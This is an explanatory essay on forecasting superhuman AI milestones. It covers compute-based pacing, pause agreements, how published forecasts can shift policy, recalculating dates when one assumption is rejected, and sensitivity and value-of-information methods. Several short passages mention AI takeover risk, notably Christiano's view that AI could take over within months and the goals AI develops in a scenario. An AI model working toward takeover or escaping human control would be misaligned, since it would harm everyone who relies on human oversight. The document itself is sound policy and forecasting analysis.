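The group would start with the pause, then adopt the second or third option, and move to the risk ceiling once competent assessors exist.

The group confidently supports aggressive pacing only from about the Automated Coder (AC) milestone onwards, though some members would start now. If governments wait for AC before applying these rules, the rules won't change when AC arrives, but they will delay SAR and everything after it. The nine-month rule would matter most if AI greatly speeds up its own development, so forecasters who expect this feedback to be weak should expect the rule to cause little delay.

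Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, calculate that capping research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Their example company starts out using 64% of its compute to make its models more capable. The formula that Tadepalli used for Anthropic gives a similar answer. If research labour stays the same, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total roughly halves the speed of software progress, so a milestone one year away would take about two years. The cap would slow a company less if it already used half its compute to serve customers.

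China limits how long such a delay could last. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from distilling their models and using their methods. The group concludes that the United States can gain at most about a year by pacing alone. After that it would have to speed up again or let China take the lead. A forecaster should treat pacing in one country as a delay of limited length, even if the law has no end date.

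A law that requires more safety research may not delay capability milestones. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, more safety research delays the milestones only if the extra compute comes from capability research rather than from customers. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 51% if the lab shifts compute from customers to safety research. That is within a percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how useful safety research is, but the source of the compute matters for any safety law, so a forecaster should check it before moving a date.

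OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting the models themselves. Developers would agree not to cross common limits, based partly on perplexity, until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other forms of pacing, partly because companies could game the measure. Their example is an extremely capable model that doesn't use the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text worse without being much less useful.

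### Plan A

An agreement between the United States and China could last much longer, since neither would have to worry as much about the other catching up. The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could provide years, and potentially decades, of extra time. Its scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A and published in July 2026, describes one such agreement in detail. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the two governments act. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the 2040 in its title is not a forecast, unlike the 2027 in *AI 2027*. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, said the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

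In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 outlines a slowdown in which each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses new training runs, probably by restricting chips to running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

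Chip factories would keep working during the pause, so anyone who broke the agreement later would have far more compute than before the pause. The AI Futures Project calls this stockpile "dry tinder". It proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which would let each country disable the other's chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running.

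Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the value of this bargain depends on what would happen without it. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and will almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent the explosion, the stockpile could cause one.

A temporary pause delays a milestone by less than the length of the pause if chips keep accumulating in the meantime. Suppose a milestone requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software improves fivefold a year, as in METR's simple model. Without a pause, the milestone is about 2.7 years away. If a three-year pause stops software progress but the stock of chips keeps growing at the same rate, the chips will supply a factor of almost 18 by the end of the pause, and the rest will take another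 1.6 years. The pause will therefore delay the milestone by less than two years. If AI can also use the extra chips to speed up research, the delay will be shorter still.

### Signs for and against a slowdown

Pressure for a slowdown was growing in late 2026, including inside the companies. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. But slower releases alone wouldn't delay SAR, since a company can reach it with models it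 never sells.

Companies also have reasons not to act alone. OpenAI argues in its blueprint for federal regulation that democratic governments, not any single lab, should decide the pace of AI. But acting together carries a legal risk. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A law requiring all the companies to slow down would largely avoid this risk.

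International efforts are moving slowly relative to a forecast of SAR in 2027. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The UN secretary-general wants a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The British government plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement that humans will always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Even if the UN and British plans succeed on schedule, they may come too late to affect a milestone in 2027, though they could matter a good deal for one in 2030.

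A long slowdown would probably require both the United States and China to take part. Before the two governments' planned talks in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to discuss the pace of AI development but warned against expecting a treaty. The new US export rule suggests that competition still shapes much of US policy, though a government might restrict a rival's access to chips while negotiating with it.

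American voters would probably accept a slowdown. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. That makes a slowdown politically safer, but people who think AI is moving too fast may not care enough to change their vote.

Turning these signs into a probability takes judgement. Leicht expects an attempt at pacing but puts no number on it, and warns that nobody has yet worked out what it would involve. Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, according to a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. An attempt could also fail or come too late. If the chance of a serious attempt before 2030 is 60%, and half of such attempts would work in time, the chance of an effective slowdown is 30%, the figure in the opening example.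 A forecaster who can only narrow that chance to between 10% and 60% should report the whole range. In the opening example, the milestone's overall chance would be 55.5% at the low end of that range and 33% at the high end.

### When a forecast changes policy

Forecasts can affect how governments act, and therefore whether the forecasts come true. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project's website. If the group's forecast of SAR in 2027 persuades governments to slow development, its assumption that there will be no deliberate slowdown will be false.

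An early date can also encourage a race. In its essay, Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and argues for tighter export controls to protect America's lead. Investors who believe the same date may pay for more chips. Nobody can tell from the forecast alone whether publishing it will delay or speed up the milestone.

Publishing an unconditional probability can make it wrong. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast, and a published forecast raises it by half a percentage point for each percentage point it gives the milestone. Using the earlier figures, the milestone's chance is 60% without a slowdown and 15% with one, or 55.5% overall before publication. But if the forecaster publishes 55.5%, the chance of a slowdown rises to about 38% and the milestone's chance falls to 43%. Publishing about 45% instead leaves the true chance at about 45%. To get the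 number right, the forecaster has to allow for readers' reactions, which nobody knows precisely. A conditional forecast avoids this particular problem, because a slowdown doesn't change what would have happened without it.

If a slowdown happens and 2030 passes without the milestone, the conditional forecast is neither refuted nor confirmed. Similarly, if an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse unless the city repairs it, and the city does, the bridge's survival doesn't show whether it would have collapsed without the repairs. An unconditional forecast can't be excused by the slowdown, because its probability was supposed to include the chance of one.

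A forecaster could abuse this defence by blaming any missed date on regulation. To prevent that, forecasters can define a slowdown in advance, for example as a law or agreement that halves the leading company's compute for capability research for at least six months. They can also publish what they expect AI to achieve before any slowdown begins. If coding uplift and time horizons are already well behind those predictions when governments intervene, the technical assumptions were probably too optimistic, whatever effect the policy has afterwards.

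## Rejecting one assumption and recalculating the date

Suppose a forecaster argues that if chips, algorithms and research talent all develop as expected, superhuman AI will arrive by 2027. A critic who shows that the assumption about chips is wrong hasn't shown that superhuman AI won't arrive by 2027. Similarly, flu causes fever, but someone who doesn't have flu may have a fever for another reason. Many readers would still conclude that superhuman AI won't arrive by 2027, a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent.

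The effect of rejecting an assumption A depends on how likely the event is with and without A. The forecaster's argument usually supplies only the chance of the event if A is true, so a critic who is certain that A is false has to estimate the chance without A separately. If the event has a 60% chance with A and a 45% chance without it, rejecting A lowers the forecast by at most 15 percentage points. Rejecting A rules the event out only if its chance without A is zero.

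### What the assumption does in the forecast

A necessary assumption is a required step in a chain, and few of the assumptions forecasters write down are necessary. A company can't rely on automated researchers until it has enough chips to run them, so a minimum amount of compute is necessary for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027. But OpenAI's compute doesn't have to triple, because Anthropic or Google might build the SAR instead.

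Other assumptions belong to one sufficient route, a set of conditions that would together produce the event, though a different set might produce it too. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes such an argument, which Yudkowsky made against Cotra's 2020 forecast of AGI around the 2050s. Yudkowsky thought AGI would come sooner, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because it would be so slow that researchers would find another approach first. Refuting one of these routes doesn't refute the other. If the two routes are independent and have a 40% and a 20% chance of working by some date, the chance that at least one works is 52%. Rejecting the likelier route lowers this to 20%, while rejecting the other lowers it only to 40%.

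Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date SAR in November 2026. Four of them show how differently a forecast can respond to the same objection:

| Method | Date for SAR | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff reports give the right growth rate |
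| Extend the share of research tasks AI has automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 | Anthropic has classified the tasks sensibly |
| Keep only the simulation runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The simulation has the right structure |

A critic who thinks staff increasingly exaggerate should move the second date later. But one who thinks the reports contain no useful information should drop that method, and the remaining three all give dates in 2027. A further method extrapolates uplift against the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives December 2027 if we accept the staff reports, but July 2027 if we assume AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, because AI's contribution must then have grown faster to reach its present size.

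The methods also share a weakness in that they rely heavily on evidence about Anthropic, especially METR's estimate of its acceleration, which outsiders can only partly check. The forecasters' confidence in 2027 may depend on that estimate, but SAR could arrive in 2027 even if the estimate is wrong. A critic who sets the estimate aside should return to something like the August forecast, in which Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

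Many assumptions affect only how fast the forecast events happen. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening during 2027. The events could still happen in the same order and for the same reasons.

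Some statements in a scenario don't support its date. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to choose the most likely main claims, but had to add details that were each unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals the AI develops in the story. Showing that a real AI would have different goals may matter a great deal for safety, but it wouldn't change the date.

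### Rejecting a date, a mechanism or eventual arrival

The forum post *My AI predictions for 2027* disputed the *AI 2027* forecast, and the critic who wrote it expected to be proved right by Christmas 2027. One reply said that the forecasters all agreed that timelines were longer than 2027, and asked for the critic's own 50% date. Without that date, readers couldn't tell whether the two sides differed by two years or fifty.

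Forecasters can move a date later without retracting everything else, though newspapers sometimes treat the change as a full retraction. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, it kept its view that people will eventually build superintelligence and might do so soon. It also pointed out that it had never confidently predicted a specific year.

A forecast's date can hold even if one of its assumed mechanisms is wrong. Davidson separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. In November 2026 he moved strongly towards the first claim but only moderately towards the second. Kwa's simulation in the METR note leaves out separate growth in research taste and never lets AI automate the last task, but its median run still reaches 99% automation in 2032. Rejecting complete automation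 is therefore not enough reason to reject that date.

Two critics can also give the same late date for unrelated reasons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that a forecaster can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they doubt that high scores mean much. It identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the startup Mechanize. A run of record scores should therefore lead a critic who expected slow benchmark progress to forecast an earlier date, but not necessarily one who distrusts benchmarks.

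Arguing that AI will never reach the milestone takes a different kind of argument, because slower growth at a steady rate still reaches any fixed threshold eventually. Suppose AI has to improve by six orders of magnitude and gains one in the first year. If each year's gain is 10% smaller than the last, AI passes the threshold in the ninth year. If each is 20% smaller, the total gain never exceeds five orders of magnitude, so AI never reaches the threshold. A critic therefore has to argue that gains will level off too early, that a ban will be permanent, or that the milestone requires something additional effective compute can't provide.

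### A worked recalculation

The effect of a speed assumption is easiest to see in a threshold model. The model below, which is only an illustration, assumes that a milestone needs six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. It uses growth rates of 3.6-fold a year for compute and 3.0-fold a year for algorithms, which are estimates that Astral Codex Ten quotes from Epoch AI.

Each year's gain is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the two growth rates.

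| Case | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Orders of magnitude needed | Gained per year | Years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3.6× | 3.0× | 6 | 1.03 | 5.8 | – |
| Slower compute | 2.0× | 3.0× | 6 | 0.78 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Slower algorithms | 3.6× | 1.3× | 6 | 0.67 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Threshold ten times higher | 3.6× | 3.0× | 7 | 1.03 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Slower compute and algorithms | 2.0× | 1.3× | 6 | 0.41 | 14.5 | 8.7 |

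Making the threshold ten times higher delays the milestone by only a year. Lowering the growth rates delays it more, because the lower rates apply in every year until the milestone.

Slower compute growth alone delays the milestone by 1.9 years, and slower algorithmic progress alone delays it by 3.1. Together they delay it by 8.7 years, more than the sum of about five, because the calculation divides by the growth rate. Slower compute removes about 0.26 orders of magnitude a year. When AI is gaining 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, that is a quarter of its progress and adds 1.9 years. After algorithms have slowed, AI gains only 0.67 a year, so the same loss is almost two fifths of its progress and adds 5.5 years.

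How much of the 8.7 years is due to slower compute depends on the order of the calculation. It is 1.9 years if compute slows first and 5.5 if it slows last. The delay from a higher threshold also depends on the growth rates. With both growth cuts in place, each extra order of magnitude takes 2.4 years, and the milestone moves to 16.9 years away. A critic with several objections should put them all into the model at once instead of adding up separate delays.

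Corrections in opposite directions can cancel. If compute grows 2.0-fold a year but algorithms improve 5.4-fold, the milestone is still 5.8 years away. If algorithms improve fivefold a year, as Kwa assumed, cutting compute growth to 2.0-fold delays the milestone by only about two months.

### When one assumption changes another

The slower-compute case keeps algorithmic progress at 3.0-fold a year. This is consistent only if researchers can keep finding better methods at the old pace while running fewer experiments than they would have with more compute. Whitfill and colleagues argued that algorithmic progress may depend on compute for experiments.

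Cutting compute growth from 3.6-fold to 2.0-fold a year reduces it to 54% of its old rate, measured in orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, it drops from 3.0-fold to about 1.8-fold a year. The milestone is then 10.7 years away instead of 7.7, and the delay rises from 1.9 years to 4.9. If only half of algorithmic progress depends on compute, and the other half depends on researchers whose numbers keep growing as before, the milestone is about 9.0 years away. All three calculations reject the same assumption, but their results differ by up to three years because they make different assumptions about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, which the critic may never have mentioned.

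Critics can therefore challenge the compute growth assumption using evidence about compute alone, but they can't always change it and leave the other inputs as they were. After changing any input, they should ask whether the forecaster's reasons for the others still hold. A slowdown in compute growth might also take months to fully affect algorithmic progress, based on an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues.

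Observed results can also link assumptions, so that rejecting one means changing another. Anthropic's progress appears to have doubled in speed. Davidson points out that anyone who accepts the speedup but doubts that AI supplied the extra research labour should raise their estimate of some other cause. That could be how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, or growth in inputs such as staff or compute for experiments.

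Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup, well short of the twelvefold one that Anthropic's staff reported, would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models, which he finds implausible. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Tadepalli estimates that this corresponds to a speedup of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

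Tadepalli also calculates that doubling compute for experiments, relative to its trend, would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Combining the two effects gives a speedup of about 1.4, which is within the range that wouldn't have surprised METR but well below its central estimate of 2. A critic who accepts both calculations has to find another cause for the rest of the doubling or argue that progress never doubled. Tadepalli expects that AI's true contribution was larger than OpenAI's survey implies. Anthropic's researchers might also have given higher answers than OpenAI's did.

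### Replacing a number with a range

Often a critic has no better number and only thinks the forecaster is too certain. The right correction is then a range. Suppose the milestone needs three to nine more orders of magnitude, with every value equally likely, and algorithms improve between 1.3-fold and 6.9-fold a year, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Compute still grows 3.6-fold a year.

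| What is uncertain | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 years | 5.8 years | 5.8 years |
| Threshold | 3.5 years | 5.8 years | 8.1 years |
| Algorithmic progress | 4.5 years | 5.8 years | 8.1 years |
| Both | 3.4 years | 5.8 years | 9.2 years |

The median doesn't change, because both ranges are centred on the original values, but the tails move a great deal. In the model, the chance of reaching the milestone within four years rises from zero with single numbers to 19% with both ranges. The late tail is longer than the early one because a growth rate below the original value adds more years than a rate equally far above it saves.

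According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Cotra's 2020 forecast was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Using a range of values for each would have raised the chance of both very early and very late dates.

A lopsided range does move the median. If the critic thinks algorithms will improve between 1.3-fold and 3.0-fold a year, the median becomes 7.0 years. This range delays the median much less than a fixed rate of 1.3-fold would.

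Some objections affect only the late tail of the forecast. Suppose the threshold is uncertain, as in the table, and compute growth falls to 2.0-fold after six years. The median stays at 5.8 years, because half of the possible thresholds are reached before the slowdown, but the 90th percentile moves from 8.1 to 8.8 years. The AI Futures Project made a related point when a reader asked whether another year of data would make its forecast more certain. It expected that the data would do so on average, but said its uncertainty might grow if the data pointed to a later date, because the forecast would then spread into years when compute and staff grow more slowly.

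Using the most likely value of every input can also give the wrong median. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two growth cuts in the worked example an independent 40% chance. Each original growth rate is then the more likely value, at 60%, and using both gives 5.8 years. But the chance that both are right is only 36%, so the median is 7.7 years. The AI Futures Project warns that running its model with median parameters sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of all its simulations.

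### Dismissing a forecast because one part is weak

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because nobody can predict a situation, it will be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog *Astral Codex Ten*, he criticized the economist Tyler Cowen for reasoning this way. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that people who worry about extinction from AI are wrongly convincing themselves that the future is predictable.

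Alexander later applied the idea to timelines. An unreliable forecast could be too late as easily as too early, but a critic who finds a flaw in one may conclude that the date is uncertain and then act as if AI were certainly far away. In August 2026, Lifland set his dates for the Automated Coder later than his model's, partly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had done the same with the model behind *AI 2027* and was glad he had. This time, the next surprise pointed to earlier dates. METR's report implied that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

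A better argument for Cowen's side is that people who distrust a forecast should fall back on whatever they would have believed without it. Suppose a model gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030, and other evidence suggests 10%. Someone who gives the two equal weight should say 35%. If they discover a serious flaw and cut the model's weight from half to a fifth, they should say 20%. That large change is legitimate, but the 10% needs a defence too. Alexander complains that people who argue from base rates choose the comparison that suits them. For example, one person might note that no major invention has killed everyone, while another might note that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors.

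Alexander's rule of assigning a 50% probability under total uncertainty doesn't work for dates. Someone who gave AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving before 2040 would be giving it no chance of arriving in the 2030s. A forecaster who knows nothing about the timing needs a wide distribution, and still has to decide where to center it.

### Defending a forecast by repairing every part

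Forecasters can make the opposite mistake when a critic shows that one input was too optimistic. They may look for another that was too pessimistic and arrive back at the old date. In the worked example, a forecaster who concedes that compute will grow only 2.0-fold a year can restore the original date by raising algorithmic progress to 5.4-fold. The higher figure might be right, but it needs evidence that the forecaster would have accepted without knowing what date it produces. A forecaster who keeps revising the inputs without ever changing the date probably chose the date first and fitted the inputs to it.

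Lifland's record doesn't fit that pattern. He moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the timelines model, and to 2035 that November. In 2026 he moved it to an earlier year.

A subtler repair is to keep the model and change its settings until its output matches new evidence. Lifland and colleagues did this when they kept only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate. Also requiring the runs to show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later.

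This kind of filtering finds the settings under which the model would have been right, but it can't test the model's structure. Suppose a rival model had given the observed speedup a 20% chance, compared with 4% for the original, and a forecaster had given the two models equal weight beforehand. After seeing the speedup, the forecaster should give the original only a sixth of the total weight. Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered runs with simpler methods and looked for the error in their model, but they couldn't reach strong conclusions about where it was.

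### When the whole forecast fails

Rejecting one assumption defeats a forecast if that assumption was necessary. If an assumption only affects the speed of progress, rejecting it lowers the growth rate, and these losses need a running total. The best unit for the total is orders of magnitude per year, because losses in that unit can be added together, unlike delays in years.

Suppose the headline forecast in the worked example was "within eight years". Six orders of magnitude in eight years requires 0.75 a year. The original assumptions give 1.03, so the rate can fall by 0.28 and the forecast still holds. Slower compute growth lowers the rate by 0.26, so the forecast barely holds. If algorithmic progress also slows in the same proportion, the total reduction is 0.47 and the forecast fails. Slower algorithmic progress alone lowers the rate by 0.36, which is also too much.

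By contrast, the forecast's headline claim would still be true even if three smaller objections were all correct. If compute grows 3.0-fold instead of 3.6-fold, algorithms improve 2.5-fold instead of 3.0-fold, and the threshold is twice as high, the milestone is 7.2 years away.

In Kwa's simulation, for example, the two assumptions that delay the date most are how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much AI has to improve to automate more of the research. Setting the first near the pessimistic end of its range moves the median only to 2034. The second moves it to 2036 only if AI needs a more than 37-fold gain in efficiency to go from automating half of research tasks to automating 73%. Kwa concluded that both would have to be unfavourable for the date to fall after 2036.

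An argument that reaches a date by several routes fails if every route is rejected, or if all of them depend on a false assumption. It then no longer supports the date, which keeps whatever probability other evidence gives it.

### How to report a partial disagreement

A useful statement of partial disagreement names the assumption, its replacement and the reason for the change. It also mentions anything else that has to change as a result, gives the new date or probability, and makes clear what the critic still accepts. For the worked example, it might read:

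The forecast of 5.8 years assumes that compute will keep growing 3.6-fold a year. Growth of 2.0-fold is more likely, because new chip factories take years to build. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, so the milestone is about 9 years away. It would be 7.7 years away if algorithmic progress kept its old pace, and 10.7 if it slowed as much as compute growth. The estimate of how much effective compute the milestone needs still looks reasonable.

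Someone who disagrees with this can see which figure to dispute. "The forecast relies on unrealistic assumptions about compute" gives them nothing to check.

Redwood Research did much the same when it rejected Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. It expected the prediction to have clearly failed by the middle of that year. But it also expected that, by early 2027, AI might make research engineering at frontier companies about twice as fast, and would succeed more often than not on tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. Readers could therefore tell that Redwood expected AI to be very capable by 2027, but less capable than Anthropic predicted.

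When the disagreement is about a mechanism, the statement should name the step at which the two forecasts part. A critic who accepts that SAR may arrive in 2027 but doubts the next step might write:

SAR has about an even chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has about a 15% chance of arriving before 2028, instead of 35–65%, because AI will need data from outside AI research, and collecting it takes time. Faster progress at Anthropic wouldn't change this estimate much, but rapid gains in fields where data are scarce would.

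## Choosing which assumption to test first

Someone with a week to spend on a forecast can't investigate every assumption behind it. The best assumption to test first is one that would change the forecast date a lot if it were wrong, and for which evidence should be available well before that date.

### How far each assumption moves the date

The simplest way to compare assumptions is one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. The forecaster changes one input from its lowest plausible value to its highest, keeps the others at their central values, and notes how far the forecast date moves. The table applies this method to the AI Futures Project's uplift model of August 2026, with Kokotajlo's medians as the central values. The range for present uplift runs from a METR study's upper figure to the average in a survey of Anthropic staff. The values 7 and 10 are only illustrative.

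| Input | Central value | Range | Wait for the Automated Coder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 2 | 1.2 to 4 | 33 to 13 months | 20 months |
| Months for uplift minus 1 to double | 5 | 3.5 to 7 | 15 to 30 months | 15 months |
| Uplift at the milestone | 20 | 10 to 32 | 16 to 25 months | 9 months |

Present uplift again has the largest effect, but the ranking depends on the range chosen for each input as well as on the model. If a forecaster were confident that present uplift was between 1.7 and 2.3, varying it across that range would move the date by less than five months, and it would rank last. Each range should therefore have the same probability of containing the input's true value, such as 80%.

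Sensitivity analysis can also show that a much-debated assumption has little effect on a forecast. Forecasters disagree about whether AI research depends more on labour or on compute. In Kwa's simulation for METR, changing labour's share from 12% to 35%, with compute making up the rest, has only a modest effect on the date when AI automates 99% of research. Kwa explains that automation makes labour grow quickly and compute is also growing quickly, so research speeds up either way. Someone forecasting that date could test this assumption later, though it may matter a great deal for what happens afterwards.

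### Assumptions that matter together

Changing one input at a time misses interactions between inputs. Suppose AI developers can work around a shortage of chips or of training data, but not both at once. The dates below are invented.

| | Enough data | Data shortage |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough chips** | 2029 | 2030 |
| **Chip shortage** | 2030 | 2037 |

Either shortage alone delays the 2029 forecast by a year, but both together delay it by eight. A forecaster who changes one assumption at a time will see only the one-year delays and may conclude that neither shortage is worth investigating.

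Variance-based methods avoid this mistake by varying all the inputs at once and calculating how much of the spread in dates comes from each. If each shortage has an independent 50% chance, the four dates are equally likely and their variance is 10.25. The average date is 2029.5 with enough chips and 2033.5 with a chip shortage, and the variance of those two averages is 4. Learning whether chips will be short would therefore remove 4 ÷ 10.25, or 39%, of the variance on average. Statisticians call this the first-order effect. It is also 39% for data, and the remaining 22% comes from the interaction between the two shortages.

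The total effect of an input is its first-order effect plus its interactions with other inputs. For chips it is 39% + 22%, or 61%, which is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew about data but not chips. A forecaster can safely ignore an input with a small total effect, but not always one with a small first-order effect, because it could still matter a lot in combination with another input.

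The example also suggests testing the assumption about chips before the one about data. Data can change the date by seven years if chips are short, but by only one year if chips are plentiful, in which case there is little reason to study data.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis partly does this. He varied one parameter at a time while drawing the others from their full ranges. A full variance-based analysis would also measure how much each combination of parameters matters. The standard version assumes that the inputs are independent, and it doesn't work on arrival dates if some simulations never reach the milestone. In that case, the forecaster can instead analyse whether the milestone arrives by a deadline.

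### What an answer would be worth

An assumption that strongly affects the forecast is a poor one to test first if nobody can learn much about it soon. Kwa's forecast date depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which may take years of data to determine. The share of research that AI has already automated is easier to investigate. Kwa suggests studying records of people using coding agents, running randomised trials, or asking staff at AI companies. To measure how fast that share is growing, he suggests repeating the trials, giving older models the jobs people now give to newer ones, or counting the tasks that AI takes over each year.

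The value of information is a way to compare questions before anyone knows the answers. It measures how much an answer would be expected to change the forecast, weighted by how likely each answer is. In its simplest form:

expected change = P(yes) × size of change if yes + P(no) × size of change if no

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2030. A leaked memo showing that a company had nearly reached it would raise the forecast to 90%, but the forecaster sees only a 2% chance of such a leak. Without one, the forecast would fall to about 49%, so the expected size of the change is 1.6 percentage points. Next year's benchmark scores might be equally likely to raise the forecast to 65% or lower it to 35%, for an expected change of 15 points. The benchmark question is therefore a much better use of the forecaster's time, even though the leak would be bigger news.

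The forecasts that would follow from the two possible answers, weighted by the probability of each answer, have to average to the current forecast. Someone who expects to move the date earlier whatever the answer is should move it now.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, tested a method for finding informative questions. The study was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so its results are evidence about the method and not about any AI timeline.

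The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate of the risk. Most interviewees described a series of worsening signs at three dates before 2100. This produced a conditional tree, a diagram in which each link shows how much one event would raise or lower the probability of the next. The team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

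McCaslin and colleagues scored questions by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would be expected to remove. If p is the present probability of extinction and q is the probability after a particular answer, then:

- change from that answer: D = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))
- present uncertainty: H = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)
- score: (P(yes) × D if yes + P(no) × D if no) ÷ H

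A question that completely settled the matter would score 100%. The best one, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. Even the benchmark question above, which would move a 50% forecast by 15 points in either direction, scores only about 6.6%.

The comparison set was the 10 AI questions with the most participants on two forecasting websites, after some filtering. The best of these scored 0.28%, and nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average as the website questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

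The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, whose users mostly choose questions that interest them, not questions that give clues about extinction. The panel was also very small, at eight people, and some of their forecasts were snap judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute told a reader who questioned one surprising result that only four to six of the experts had forecast each event. The scores also depend on how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check most of that before 2030. Still, a ninefold difference is large enough to suggest that critics should ask a forecaster what would change the forecast before choosing a test themselves.

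### How little one question settles

An answer can inform two people without bringing their views closer together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find questions whose answers would do both. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

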